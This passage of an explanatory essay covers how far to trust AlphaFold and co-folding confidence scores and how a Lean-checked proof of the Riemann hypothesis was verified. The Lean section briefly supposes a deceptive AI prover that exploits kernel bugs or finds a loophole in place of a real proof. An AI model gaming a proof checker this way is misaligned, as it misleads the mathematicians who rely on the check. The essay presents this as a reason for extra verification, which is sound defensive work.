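Suppose a residue has 20 such neighbours. The prediction gets 8 of the distances right to within 0.5 Å, 14 to within 1 Å, 18 to within 2 Å and all 20 to within 4 Å. The shares are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, which average 0.75, so the residue scores 75.

Low scores overstate a model's accuracy, because some distances match by chance. When Mariani and colleagues used all the atoms to score 200 models with entirely the wrong fold, the median score was 20 out of 100.

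During training, AlphaFold predicted structures that experimenters had already determined, so its developers could calculate the true lDDT of every residue. A small separate part of the network learned to predict that number from the network's internal representation of the residue. A new protein has no experimental structure to compare with, but this part still produces an estimate, called the predicted lDDT, or pLDDT.

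The developers trained AlphaFold only on PDB structures released by 30 April 2018, then tested these estimates on 10,795 protein chains released later. Across these chains, pLDDT had a correlation of 0.76 with the true lDDT. A newer structure can closely resemble one in the training data, but AlphaFold's median backbone error was still only 1.46 Å on 3,144 newer chains that had no close relative there.

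Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, made the same comparison for about 2.8 million residues. On the line they fitted, residues with a pLDDT of 90 had an average true score of about 89, and those with a pLDDT of 70 averaged about 70. So pLDDT is calibrated in the sense that it is close to the true score on average, although it is not a probability of being right. However, individual residues often fall well above or below the line, and the test could include only proteins whose structures researchers had determined.

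Biologists usually treat 90 and 70 as cut-offs. Above 90, about 80% of side chains point in the right direction as they leave the backbone. Above 70, the backbone is generally correct but more side chains are wrong. In human proteins, 36% of residues score above 90 and 58% above 70.

Not all of the low scores are failures. According to *pLDDT*, a guide from EMBL-EBI, which hosts the AlphaFold database, a region can score low either because AlphaFold lacks the information to predict its shape or because the region is disordered, meaning that it has no fixed shape. An earlier study estimated that 37% to 50% of residues in human proteins are disordered. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues found that pLDDT identified disordered regions about as well as the best specialised programs.

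### Two good halves in an unknown arrangement

Many proteins consist of several domains, sections that fold into compact shapes of their own. A flexible stretch of chain may connect them, letting them move relative to each other. Mariani and colleagues designed lDDT to compare only nearby atoms so that it wouldn't penalise a model for this movement. Most of a residue's neighbours within 15 Å are in its own domain, so if AlphaFold predicts two domains perfectly but puts one on the wrong side of the other, nearly all the residues can still deserve a high pLDDT.

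A second score, predicted aligned error or PAE, covers this. Imagine laying the predicted structure over the real one so that they match at residue Y. The PAE for residues X and Y is the distance by which AlphaFold expects X to be out of place. A protein with 300 residues has 300 × 300 of these values, which the database displays as a square coloured in shades of green. For an invented protein with two domains, they might average out like this:

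| | Expected error in domain A | Expected error in domain B |
|---|---|---|
| Structures matched at a residue in A | 2 Å | 25 Å |
| Structures matched at a residue in B | 25 Å | 2 Å |

Each domain is probably right, but the picture provides almost no information about how the domains fit together. As a rough guide, UCSF RBVI's *AlphaFold Error Estimates* treats estimated errors below 5 Å between two domains as a confident placement.

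EMBL-EBI's *PAE* gives the example of a human protein called mediator of DNA damage checkpoint protein 1. Its two domains appear close together in the predicted structure, but the PAE between them is so high that their relative positions are essentially random. AlphaFold has to put the second domain somewhere to output a complete structure, so someone looking only at the picture might conclude that the two interact.

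### Letting the crystal correct the prediction

Crystallographers can use predictions without first deciding whether they are right. They use molecular replacement, a method much older than AlphaFold, to estimate the missing phases from a model that resembles the protein in the crystal. The model used to come from a related protein whose structure was already in the PDB. If there wasn't one, they usually needed an extra experiment, such as measuring the distinctive way certain heavier atoms in the crystal scatter X-rays.

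With AlphaFold, the procedure goes roughly as follows.

1. Software removes residues with a pLDDT below 70, since they are unlikely to have the same shape in the crystal. It converts the remaining scores into weights, so that less certain atoms count for less. It can also split the prediction into domains.

2. A search program tries the prediction in different orientations and positions within the crystal. It looks for an arrangement that would scatter X-rays in the measured pattern.

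3. The placed model provides approximate phases. Combined with the measured strengths, they give a first electron density map.

4. Crystallographers or their software adjust the model to fit the map, delete parts that don't fit and build parts that are missing. The better model gives better phases and a clearer map, so they repeat the process.

Terwilliger, Afonine and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction*, automated this and added a loop in which AlphaFold makes a new prediction using the corrected model as a template. They tested it on 215 recent structures that the original researchers had solved with the extra experiment, which people typically do when they expect molecular replacement to fail, but they left out the data from that experiment. The software found a placement for 208 of the predictions and produced a largely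 correct map for 187 of the 215 structures (87%).

Crystallographers can usually tell from the measured data when an attempt has failed. One check is the placement score, which measures how much better the placed model explains the data than a random arrangement of atoms would. Another is the free *R* value, which measures how badly the model predicts a small part of the X-ray data that was set aside while the model was fitted to the rest. The successful attempts had a median free *R* of 0.30, while most of the failures had a value above 0.5, a very poor placement score, or both.

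A map made with phases from a model tends to look like that model, including its mistakes, so a crystallographer who judged the fit only by eye could be fooled. The free *R* provides an independent check because it is calculated from data that were set aside.

For these reasons, a crystallographer usually loses little by trusting a wrong prediction. If the predicted fold is wrong, the search normally fails, and only some computer time is lost. If one loop is wrong, the crystallographer can usually see the error in the map and rebuild the loop. By contrast, a grandmaster who follows a bad engine line may not discover the mistake until the game is lost.

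Confidence scores still help, because researchers use them to choose which parts of a prediction go into the search. In successful attempts, an average of 90% of residues had a pLDDT of at least 70, compared with 50% in failed ones. PAE can also affect whether the search succeeds. In *The success rate of processed predicted models in molecular replacement*, Keegan, Simpkin and Rigden (2024) describe solving a structure by splitting the prediction according to its PAE, after splitting it by the positions of its atoms had failed.

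### What the cut-off at 70 throws away

A fixed cut-off is convenient but discards some good predictions. In *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* (2025), researchers at Duke University sorted the low-scoring parts of human proteins into four types. They checked whether each part packs against the rest of the protein, as folded regions do, and whether its bonds and angles are physically realistic.

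| Type | Packed against the protein? | Geometry | Use of the predicted positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-predictive | Yes | Realistic | Can be close to the real structure |
| Pseudostructure | No | Realistic | Misleading, since it resembles badly formed pieces of real structure |
| Barbed wire | No | Many errors | None |
| Unphysical | Yes | Many errors | Little or none; the chain may even pass through itself |

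Barbed wire gets its name from its wide, spiky coils. The researchers suspect that in these regions AlphaFold never really made a prediction and just strung the residues together to fill a gap. If so, the strange geometry is helpful, because nobody familiar with proteins would mistake it for a real structure. Most barbed wire has a pLDDT below 50. Pseudostructure is harder to filter out because its pLDDT ranges from 20 to 70.

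The most striking near-predictive regions are in a group of proteins that help cells start making other proteins. AlphaFold gave two of them low or very low scores, but its predictions closely match a structure from cryo-electron microscopy.

It isn't clear how often this happens. The researchers found 551 predictions with a near-predictive stretch of at least 30 residues, but only 35 had an experimental structure that covered much of the low-scoring part. Many of these regions may fold only when they bind to something else, which would make them hard to study by experiment. A prediction can look like a well-packed protein and still be wrong, and the Duke researchers consider this the most dangerous kind of error. Near-predictive regions are therefore good candidates for molecular replacement, where experimental data can show whether they are wrong, but a poor basis for conclusions without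 such data.

### Checking predictions against 102 crystal maps

Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*, also tested AlphaFold against the X-ray measurements, using the 102 of the 215 redeterminations with the best free *R* values. The software had made the maps for these from the X-ray data and AlphaFold's predictions, without the models that the original researchers had deposited. Any bias left in the maps should therefore favour AlphaFold, so where a deposited model fits the map and the prediction doesn't, the prediction is probably wrong.

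The deposited models fitted the maps much better than the predictions did, with an average correlation of 0.86 compared with 0.56. The team then laid each prediction over the deposited model and measured how far apart the matching alpha carbons were. To see how much of this might be normal variation, they did the same with 926 pairs of high-quality crystal structures, each pair showing the same protein packed differently in the crystal.

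| | Median error | Errors over 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| pLDDT above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| pLDDT 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| pLDDT 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| pLDDT below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Two crystals of the same protein | 0.3 Å | 5% |

pLDDT clearly separates better predictions from worse ones. But even in the top band, the errors were about twice as large as the differences between two crystals, so the protein's natural flexibility can't explain all of them.

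The medians also don't show a small number of very large errors. A residue with a pLDDT above 90 is usually within a fraction of an ångström of its measured position, but sometimes several ångströms away. About 86% of the residues in this sample scored above 90. If the rates in the table apply to them, roughly two thirds of all errors over 2 Å were in this band, even though it had the lowest error rate. Someone who checked only the residues below 90 would then have missed most of these errors.

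This doesn't mean pLDDT is badly calibrated, because pLDDT scores local shape, while the table measures each atom's position after the whole structures are aligned. A perfectly predicted domain in the wrong place therefore counts as an error in the table. Across whole chains, the typical difference between predicted and deposited backbones was 1.0 Å, compared with 0.6 Å between crystals of the same protein. When the team smoothly bent one structure in each pair to remove long-range distortion, the difference fell to 0.4 Å for both comparisons. Much of the predictions' extra error was therefore in how distant parts of the protein fit together.

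Bending the backbone can't correct the side chains, which often matter most for how a protein works. The team transferred each predicted side chain onto the deposited backbone to compare it with the map. Among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20% of side chains were positioned substantially differently from the deposited ones, and 7% were clearly incompatible with the data. Between pairs of crystals, the figures were 6% and 2%. AlphaFold did no better on residues that the original researchers had discussed in their papers, presumably because they were important. Of those 733 side chains, 53 (7%) were clearly incompatible with the data.

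The sample was probably easier than average. Its typical error per chain was less than half what DeepMind found in a much larger set of recent structures. Only about 2% of its residues scored between 70 and 80, and another 2% below 70, so the error rates for those two bands are uncertain.

### A hypothesis or a replacement?

Where AlphaFold's predictions and the deposited models disagreed, the deposited models fitted Terwilliger and colleagues' maps much better. This is strong evidence that mistakes in the deposited models do not generally explain the disagreements, though they might explain a few, because parts of those models rest on unclear data. Terwilliger and colleagues also point out that AlphaFold 2 leaves out drugs, metal ions and other molecules that may be bound to the protein and affect its shape. They recommend treating predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and confirming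 the details by experiment, although some scientists had described AlphaFold's accuracy as comparable to that of experiments.

The case for replacing experiments with AlphaFold is strongest for the extra one that crystallographers used to need to find the phases. Keegan and colleagues examined 406 recent structures that researchers had solved with this extra experiment. AlphaFold predictions, either whole or with their low-scoring parts removed, were enough to solve 349 of them (86%). After further work, including splitting predictions into domains and trying other prediction programs, only 3% remained unsolved. They conclude that researchers could reserve the extra experiment mainly for difficult proteins, such as those with few known relatives. But researchers still have to grow the crystal and measure how it scatters X-rays, and those measurements make it safe to start from a prediction.

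Predictions can also be accurate enough to use without new measurements. Biologists who compare distantly related proteins to learn how they evolved often study differences of 2 or 3 Å, so a typical error of 1 Å may not affect their conclusions. Drug design requires much more precision. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues fitted a known drug candidate into a pocket in the predicted structure of DGAT2, an enzyme that helps the body store fat. The pocket had a median pLDDT of 93.7 and the fit looked plausible, but they presented it as a hypothesis for experiments to confirm.

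Suppose 15 side chains line a pocket like this, and each independently has a 7% chance of being clearly wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is then 1 − 0.93¹⁵, or about 66%. Errors may be rarer in a pocket with such high scores, and not every wrong side chain would affect the drug. Even so, a chemist about to spend months modifying a molecule to fit the pocket has good reason to get an experimental structure first, preferably with the molecule in place.

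## AlphaFold: when high confidence misleads

pLDDT estimates how closely a prediction would match an experimental structure, and on average it does this well. But biologists often have a different question. They may want to know whether the protein has a second shape, or whether it would keep this one after a mutation. A score that is well calibrated for the first question can mislead someone who uses it to answer the others.

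### Proteins with two folds

A protein's chain can coil into helices or run back and forth to form flat sheets. Most proteins settle into one arrangement of these, but fold-switching proteins have two and switch between them when, for example, they bind to a partner. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) tested AlphaFold on 92 fold-switching proteins in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*. The Protein Data Bank contained both structures of each protein, so AlphaFold 2 had probably learned from both.

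With standard settings, AlphaFold 2 predicted both folds for 11 of the 92 proteins, and AlphaFold 3 did so for seven. AF-cluster, a method that runs AlphaFold 2 on small groups of related sequences to bring out alternative shapes, predicted both for 18. Pooling more than 280,000 predictions from all the methods raised the total to 32, or 35%. The researchers also tested seven proteins with a fold missing from the training data, and AlphaFold predicted that fold for only one.

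A biologist who gets only one of a protein's two folds still has a correct structure, but the confidence scores are more worrying. About 30% of all AF-cluster predictions matched neither real fold, compared with nearly 70% of its highest-ranked predictions. Choosing the most confident prediction therefore made an error more likely. The researchers saw a similar trend with AlphaFold 2's standard settings.

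Chakravarty and colleagues think AlphaFold memorised some of the structures it predicts. One section of the bacterial protein RfaH is a bundle of helices until the protein binds to its partners, and then the section refolds into a sheet. In the laboratory, this section also forms a sheet when it is on its own. The researchers gave AlphaFold the sequence of that section alone, without the related sequences it normally uses, and all 25 predictions were helical bundles. Repeating the prediction to check it would not have revealed the error.

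Newer programs haven't solved the problem. According to the review *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, deep learning models, including AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2, still tend to predict a single conformation. *Modeling Alternative Conformational States in CASP16* reports that in the 2024 round of CASP, the blind test that AlphaFold entered in 2020, accuracy was significantly lower for proteins with several states than it had been for single-state proteins.

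### Missing partners and mutations

Some disordered regions take a fixed shape only when they attach to something, which biologists call conditional folding. Crystallographers can usually see such a region only in its folded state. A prediction of that state may deserve a high pLDDT and still be misleading about the protein on its own, when the region is disordered. *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* cites evidence that AlphaFold gives high scores to some disordered regions, especially those that fold conditionally, and warns that pLDDT alone can't identify disorder.

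The Duke researchers' software separates high-scoring residues that pack against the rest of the protein from those that don't. A confidently predicted helix that touches no other part of the protein may need a partner missing from the prediction to hold it in shape.

Terwilliger and colleagues warn that AlphaFold's predictions can leave out bound molecules. AlphaFold 3 can include many of these molecules, but supplying them doesn't always help. Chakravarty and colleagues gave it as many of the fold switchers' partners as they could, and it succeeded on seven proteins, only two of which AlphaFold 2 had missed.

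AlphaFold's predictions also change little when a protein is mutated. AlphaFold relies on related sequences and known structures, and a search for these will probably return the same results after a small change to the protein. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, suggest that this is the reason. A biologist who asks whether a mutation destroys a protein may just get the normal structure back.

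Even a large difference in sequence may not be enough for AlphaFold to predict different structures. The human proteins BCCIPα and BCCIPβ share 80% of their sequence, but their experimental structures are completely different. AlphaFold gives BCCIPα the structure of BCCIPβ. This might be correct for BCCIPα alone, because experimenters have only determined its structure with a partner attached. But adding the partner to the input didn't change the prediction.

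### Impossible binding sites

AlphaFold 3 and similar co-folding programs predict the structure of a protein together with the molecules bound to it. Drug designers want to know the pose of a small molecule, or ligand, meaning its position and orientation in the protein. Masters and colleagues tested whether four of these programs take account of the forces that hold a ligand in place.

They began with CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. They made three altered versions of the protein, each with different changes to all 11 residues whose side chains touch the ATP, and used each program to make new predictions. They also ran physics-based simulations to estimate how likely ATP was to stay bound.

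| Change to the 11 residues | Chance that ATP is bound, from simulation | Predictions from the four programs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | ATP close to its known pose |
| All replaced with glycine, which has almost no side chain | 42% | Same binding mode |
| All replaced with phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water | 0% | Two programs kept ATP entirely in the pocket, and the others still favoured it |
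| Each replaced with a residue of very different size and polarity | 0% | ATP still in the pocket, in much the same pose |

The glycine result may not be a mistake, since ATP might well still bind. In the other two tests, the programs put ATP where it couldn't fit or where nothing would hold it, and some predictions had atoms overlapping. CDK2 with ATP was in the training data, so the researchers repeated the tests on a protein that wasn't. Three of the programs again barely moved the ligand, and the fourth had failed to find the right pose even without the changes.

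They then tested AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes. Among predictions with confidence above 80, it placed the ligand correctly in 78% of the unaltered proteins. After the changes, it still put the ligand in the same place in 42% to 52% of cases, depending on the type of change.

Altering the ligand gave more mixed results. The researchers blocked, one at a time, the groups that glucose uses to bind to its protein. Boltz-1 kept even the fully blocked molecule near the original site, while Chai-1 moved the glucose away after the first change. Masters and colleagues call Chai-1's response the expected one, but in their own simulations the glucose was still bound 81% of the time after that change, so Chai-1 may have been too sensitive.

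No chemist would fill a binding site with 11 phenylalanines, so these tests can't provide an error rate for normal use. They do show that a program can predict a familiar pose even after the reasons for that pose are gone. A chemist studying how a mutation makes a virus resistant to a drug needs predictions that change when those reasons are gone. Masters and colleagues also looked for signs of which proteins were most susceptible, but found none in the protein's family, the number of similar training examples or the properties of the pocket. None of these gives a chemist a warning comparable to the ring that a Go player can see on the board.

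### Runs N' Poses

Researchers usually test co-folding programs on structures released after the programs' training data ends, but these new structures often closely resemble old ones. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, account for this resemblance with a benchmark called Runs N' Poses, first published in 2025. The benchmark contains 2,600 protein–ligand complexes released after September 2021, the training cutoff for the four main programs they tested.

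They scored each complex's similarity to every complex in the training data by multiplying the share of the binding pocket that the two have in common by how closely their ligands overlap in shape and chemical features. If a complex shares 90% of its pocket with a training complex and the ligands overlap by 50%, its similarity is 45 out of 100. A prediction counted as a success if the ligand was within 2 Å of its true position and the distances between ligand and protein were accurate.

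All four programs did worse as similarity fell. In *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go*, the computational chemist Walters describes the decline as almost linear. Most studies of co-folding report success rates of 80% to 90%, but Walters notes that performance drops noticeably below this once similarity is under 80.

Three further results suggest that the programs mostly reproduce poses from their training data. Older physics-based software, when given the true shape of the protein, did about equally well at every level of similarity to known complexes, so the unfamiliar ones were not inherently harder. The co-folding programs usually found the right pocket but placed the ligand wrongly inside it. On familiar cases, copying the ligand's pose from the most similar known complex worked nearly as well as AlphaFold 3, although the copying method had the unrealistic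 advantage of being given the right complex to copy.

Boltz-2 was trained on over 25,000 more PDB entries than Boltz-1. The extra entries made more of the test cases familiar, but Škrinjar and colleagues found no clear improvement on the unfamiliar ones.

Programs can fail on familiar proteins too. Walters describes a study in which AstraZeneca researchers tested programs on 16 proteins, each with one known ligand in its main pocket and another in a different pocket. The programs often put the second ligand in the main pocket. Walters repeated the test with Boltz-1, and in most cases the second ligand was more than 10 Å out of place. The correct structures were probably in the training data, but structures with a ligand in the main pocket far outnumbered them.

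### What ipTM measures

Co-folding programs attach a score called ipTM, for interface predicted template modelling, to the way the parts of a complex fit together. It uses the same kind of error estimate as PAE, but only between different molecules. A position with an expected error of *e* ångströms contributes

1 / (1 + (*e*/*d*₀)²),

where *d*₀ depends on the size of the complex and is about 5 Å for 200 residues. An error of 1 Å then contributes 0.96, and an error of 15 Å only 0.1. The program averages these contributions, repeats the calculation for matches at other residues, and reports the highest average.

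An ipTM score is between 0 and 1, but it isn't a probability. Škrinjar and colleagues found that the cut-off that best separated correct poses from wrong ones was 0.75 for Chai-1, 0.92 for AlphaFold 3, 0.95 for Boltz-1 and 0.99 for Protenix. A score of 0.9 would therefore pass with Chai-1 and fail with the other three.

With these cut-offs, Boltz-1's score classified 70% to 90% of its poses correctly, while the other programs' scores classified less than 75% correctly. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, because the researchers used equal numbers of correct and wrong poses. The scores separated correct from wrong poses about as well for unfamiliar complexes as for familiar ones.

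A given confidence score is weaker evidence that a pose is correct when the complex is unfamiliar. Suppose 70% of correct poses and 30% of wrong ones score above a cut-off. If 80% of a program's poses are correct, as they might be for familiar complexes, about 90% of those above the cut-off will be correct. If only 20% are correct, as they might be for unfamiliar ones, the figure is about 37%. A chemist therefore has to know how familiar the complex is to interpret the score.

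*Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga, 2026) converts AlphaFold's interface scores into well-calibrated probabilities that a predicted interface reaches a given quality. The method, isotonic calibration, fits a curve from the score to the observed success rate, with the constraint that the curve never falls as the score rises. The resulting probabilities are much easier to use than the raw scores. But a single curve reflects the mix of complexes used to fit it, so the probabilities could still be too high for an unfamiliar type of complex.

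### The models of 2026

In February 2026 DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced IsoDDE, a proprietary system that more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the least familiar complexes in Runs N' Poses (similarity of 20 or less). Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist, told Scientific American that this is "the really hard problem". The group has only 76 cases in the version of the benchmark on Polaris' *Runs N' Poses* page, but the result suggests that the decline is not inevitable in such programs.

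Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* tested three open models, ESMFold2, Protenix-v2 and OpenDDE, and confirmed that all of them beat AlphaFold 3. Many earlier claims of this kind had failed under independent testing. But better average accuracy doesn't establish that these models respond properly to a disrupted binding site.

Even the older programs can do well on new ligands for a suitable protein. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* tested three of them on a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. AlphaFold 3 put the centre of the ligand within 2.5 Å of its true position in 92% of 489 structures, compared with 80% for conventional docking software. The study found that co-folding could accurately reproduce poses of ligands unlike those in the training data. But the study covered only one protein, and a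 ligand with its centre in the right place can still be oriented incorrectly.

Choosing among predictions also remains difficult. *Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes* found that generating more predictions made a correct one more likely, but that all the programs had trouble identifying it. At CASP17, whose conference opened on 30 November 2026, a Chinese team came first in several categories. Xinhua reports that the team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel and then selects the best model.

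### How far the scores' defenders are right

Many of these failures arguably come from misuse. pLDDT was never meant to detect second folds or harmful mutations, and a high score for one real fold of a switching protein is correct. But a user who sees only a confident picture may not realise that the score doesn't answer their question. Misuse is a less convincing explanation for the high-ranked predictions that matched neither fold, and it doesn't explain the Runs N' Poses results, because co-folding programs are meant to predict where new ligands bind.

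Developers of those programs also respond that most drug discovery involves proteins and ligands similar to known ones. In Runs N' Poses, 75% of the ligands had a similarity above 50. Walters reports that many people in drug discovery believe instead that most of the effort goes into new targets, and thinks the truth is somewhere in between.

One working rule among biologists is to look up the most similar structure in the PDB before interpreting a confidence score. A close match is a reason for more trust, but Škrinjar and colleagues warn that a small change to a ligand can alter its pose, and a program may still confidently predict the old one. Masters and colleagues recommend checking for overlapping atoms and mismatched charges, rerunning the program with different random starting points, and using physical simulations before important decisions. Disagreement between runs is a useful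 warning, but the 25 identical errors on RfaH show that agreement is weak evidence of accuracy.

Walters uses co-folding to decide which experiment to do next. If a predicted pose has a ligand touching a residue, a chemist can change that residue in the laboratory and see whether the ligand still binds. Changing it only in the program would be a poor substitute, because the program might predict the same pose either way.

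## Mathematics: accepting a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody has read

Drug designers can test a predicted pose in the laboratory, but mathematicians rely on proofs, because a general theorem usually covers infinitely many cases and can't be tested this way. Until recently, somebody had to read a proof to find out whether it was correct. In November 2026 mathematicians accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in their subject, because several programs had checked every step, although no human had read it through.

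### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is software in which people write a proof as code and a computer checks it. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
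  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line is the formal statement that, for any two propositions *p* and *q*, if "*p* and *q*" is true, then "*q* and *p*" is true. The letter *h* names the assumption that *p* and *q* are both true.

The second line is the proof. A proof of "*q* and *p*" consists of a proof of *q* followed by a proof of *p*. The right half of the assumption gives *q*, and the left half gives *p*. If the author had put the halves in the wrong order, Lean would reject the theorem because a proof of *p* would be where a proof of *q* belongs.

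Longer proofs work the same way. Each step must follow from the assumptions, earlier theorems or axioms (basic statements that mathematicians accept without proof) by one of a few fixed rules. The kernel, a small part of Lean, checks each step.

People and AI models mostly write short commands called tactics instead of writing out millions of such steps by hand. A tactic might tell Lean to simplify an equation or look for a theorem that applies. It can be a large, complicated program, but it only constructs a detailed proof for the kernel to check. If a bug makes that proof invalid, the kernel should reject it. Proofs can also use any theorem in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which Hales says contains nearly 300,000 theorems in 2.5 million lines of code.

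Whether the kernel accepts a proof depends only on the statement and the proof. If an AI model gets 99 of every 100 proofs wrong, the kernel rejects those 99, and the one it accepts is as reliable as a checked proof by a careful mathematician. A chess player has to consider how good an engine is in a particular kind of position, but someone with a checked proof doesn't need to know how good the prover was or whether it was deceptive.

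This assumes that the check is sound, and a dishonest prover could try to attack it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may exploit bugs in Lean or mislead people about what the code proves. Malicious attempts call for extra checks, which mathematicians now also run on important AI-generated proofs because an AI model may find a loophole instead of a proof.

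### Computer proofs before 2026

Mathematicians have argued about trusting computers since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem. It states that four colours are enough to colour any map without two neighbouring regions matching. Appel and Haken reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, which a computer took more than 1,000 hours to check. Many mathematicians were uncomfortable with a proof that nobody could check by hand. In 2005 Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner completed a formal proof in the proof assistant Coq, so people no longer had to trust Appel and Haken's programs.

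In 1996 EQP, a program written by William McCune, solved the Robbins problem, which had been open since the 1930s. The problem was whether a certain set of three equations is enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". EQP found the proof on its own in about eight days, but the proof was short enough for people to check, so they didn't have to trust the program.

In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek produced a proof that was far too long for anyone to read. It concerned Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 that satisfy *a*² + *b*² = *c*². They showed that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be split into two groups so that neither contains a complete triple, but that the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. Anyone can confirm the first claim by going through the split they found. The second claim is about every possible split,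 and a separate program checked its 200-terabyte proof.

Hales's own proof of the Kepler conjecture shows how hard such work can be for human referees. The conjecture, from 1611, states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Hales announced a proof in 1998 that combined a long written argument with extensive computation. After years of work, a dozen referees could report only that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a project to produce a formal proof, which took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines of code.

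AI has made this kind of translation much faster. Hales reports that in September 2026 Anthropic took 11 days to produce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean.

People don't have to understand a proof to check it formally. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked users of the proof assistant Lean to check a theorem of his because he still had doubts about the proof. Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* (2021) describes the result, completed in June 2021, as a proof assistant's first real contribution to research at the leading edge of mathematics. *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* notes that the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. But Scholze had written that proof and could explain it, whereas the Riemann proof had no author who understood all of it.

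### What the Riemann hypothesis states

For any number *s* greater than 1, the Riemann zeta function is the infinite sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended this function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part, and linked the points where it equals zero to the prime numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis states that every other zero has a real part of exactly ½. Computers had checked more than 12 trillion of these zeros without finding an exception, but there are infinitely many.

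The hypothesis limits how irregular the primes can be. A formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many primes there are up to a number *x*. For *x* = 1,000,000 it gives about 78,628, and the true number is 78,498, so the estimate is 130 too high. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then for every *x* of at least 2,657 the error is less than

√*x* · ln *x* / (8π),

which is about 550 when *x* is a million. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that depend on the hypothesis being true.

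### Seventeen million lines and no paper

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. It had about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. It also covered the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, which mathematicians use to study, for example, how many primes end in a particular digit.

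Alpöge didn't publish a paper. He first said the written version was over 250,000 pages long, but later called that figure a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the real length at 60,000 pages. A referee who read 20 pages a day would need more than eight years to finish. The code was hardly easier to follow, because only one of the files had any comments, according to *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026).

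Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published a guide to judging AI-generated Lean proofs, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises his four questions:

1. Does the formal statement match the intended one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
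4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

Andrew Sutherland of MIT began checking the proof on the day of its release and published a log, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). The table shows the log's main entries as of 22:05 UTC.

| Check | Question | Result | Finished (UTC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | 2 | No errors | 16:43 |
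| Run every compiled file through Lean's kernel again | 3, 4 | All accepted | about 18:17 |
| Check the whole proof with nanoda, a separate kernel | 4 | Accepted | 19:05 |
| Check the whole proof with con-leche, another kernel | 4 | Accepted | 21:19 |
| Compare the statements using con-leche | 3 | All five theorems match | 21:19 |
| Check every file with lean4lean, another kernel | 4 | All accepted | about 21:55 |
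| Run Lean's official comparison tool | 3, 4 | Statements and axioms passed | kernels still running |

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof had passed all four tests and that they had "full confidence" in it.

### Reading the statement

The kernel can't check whether a formal statement says what the mathematician meant, so people have to. A small slip can change a statement completely. Buzzard's example is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that accidentally allows zeros, which makes it false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

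This was easier than usual for the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib already contained a definition of it that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted, and Alpöge's main theorem used that definition. In ordinary notation, the definition is:

For every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* ≠ 1, and *s* ≠ −2(*n* + 1) for every *n* = 0, 1, 2, …, then the real part of *s* is ½.

The condition with *n* excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one there by convention. Excluding *s* = 1 keeps that value from affecting the hypothesis. A number theorist can compare this with a textbook in a few minutes, though they also have to read or trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function.

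### Compiling the code

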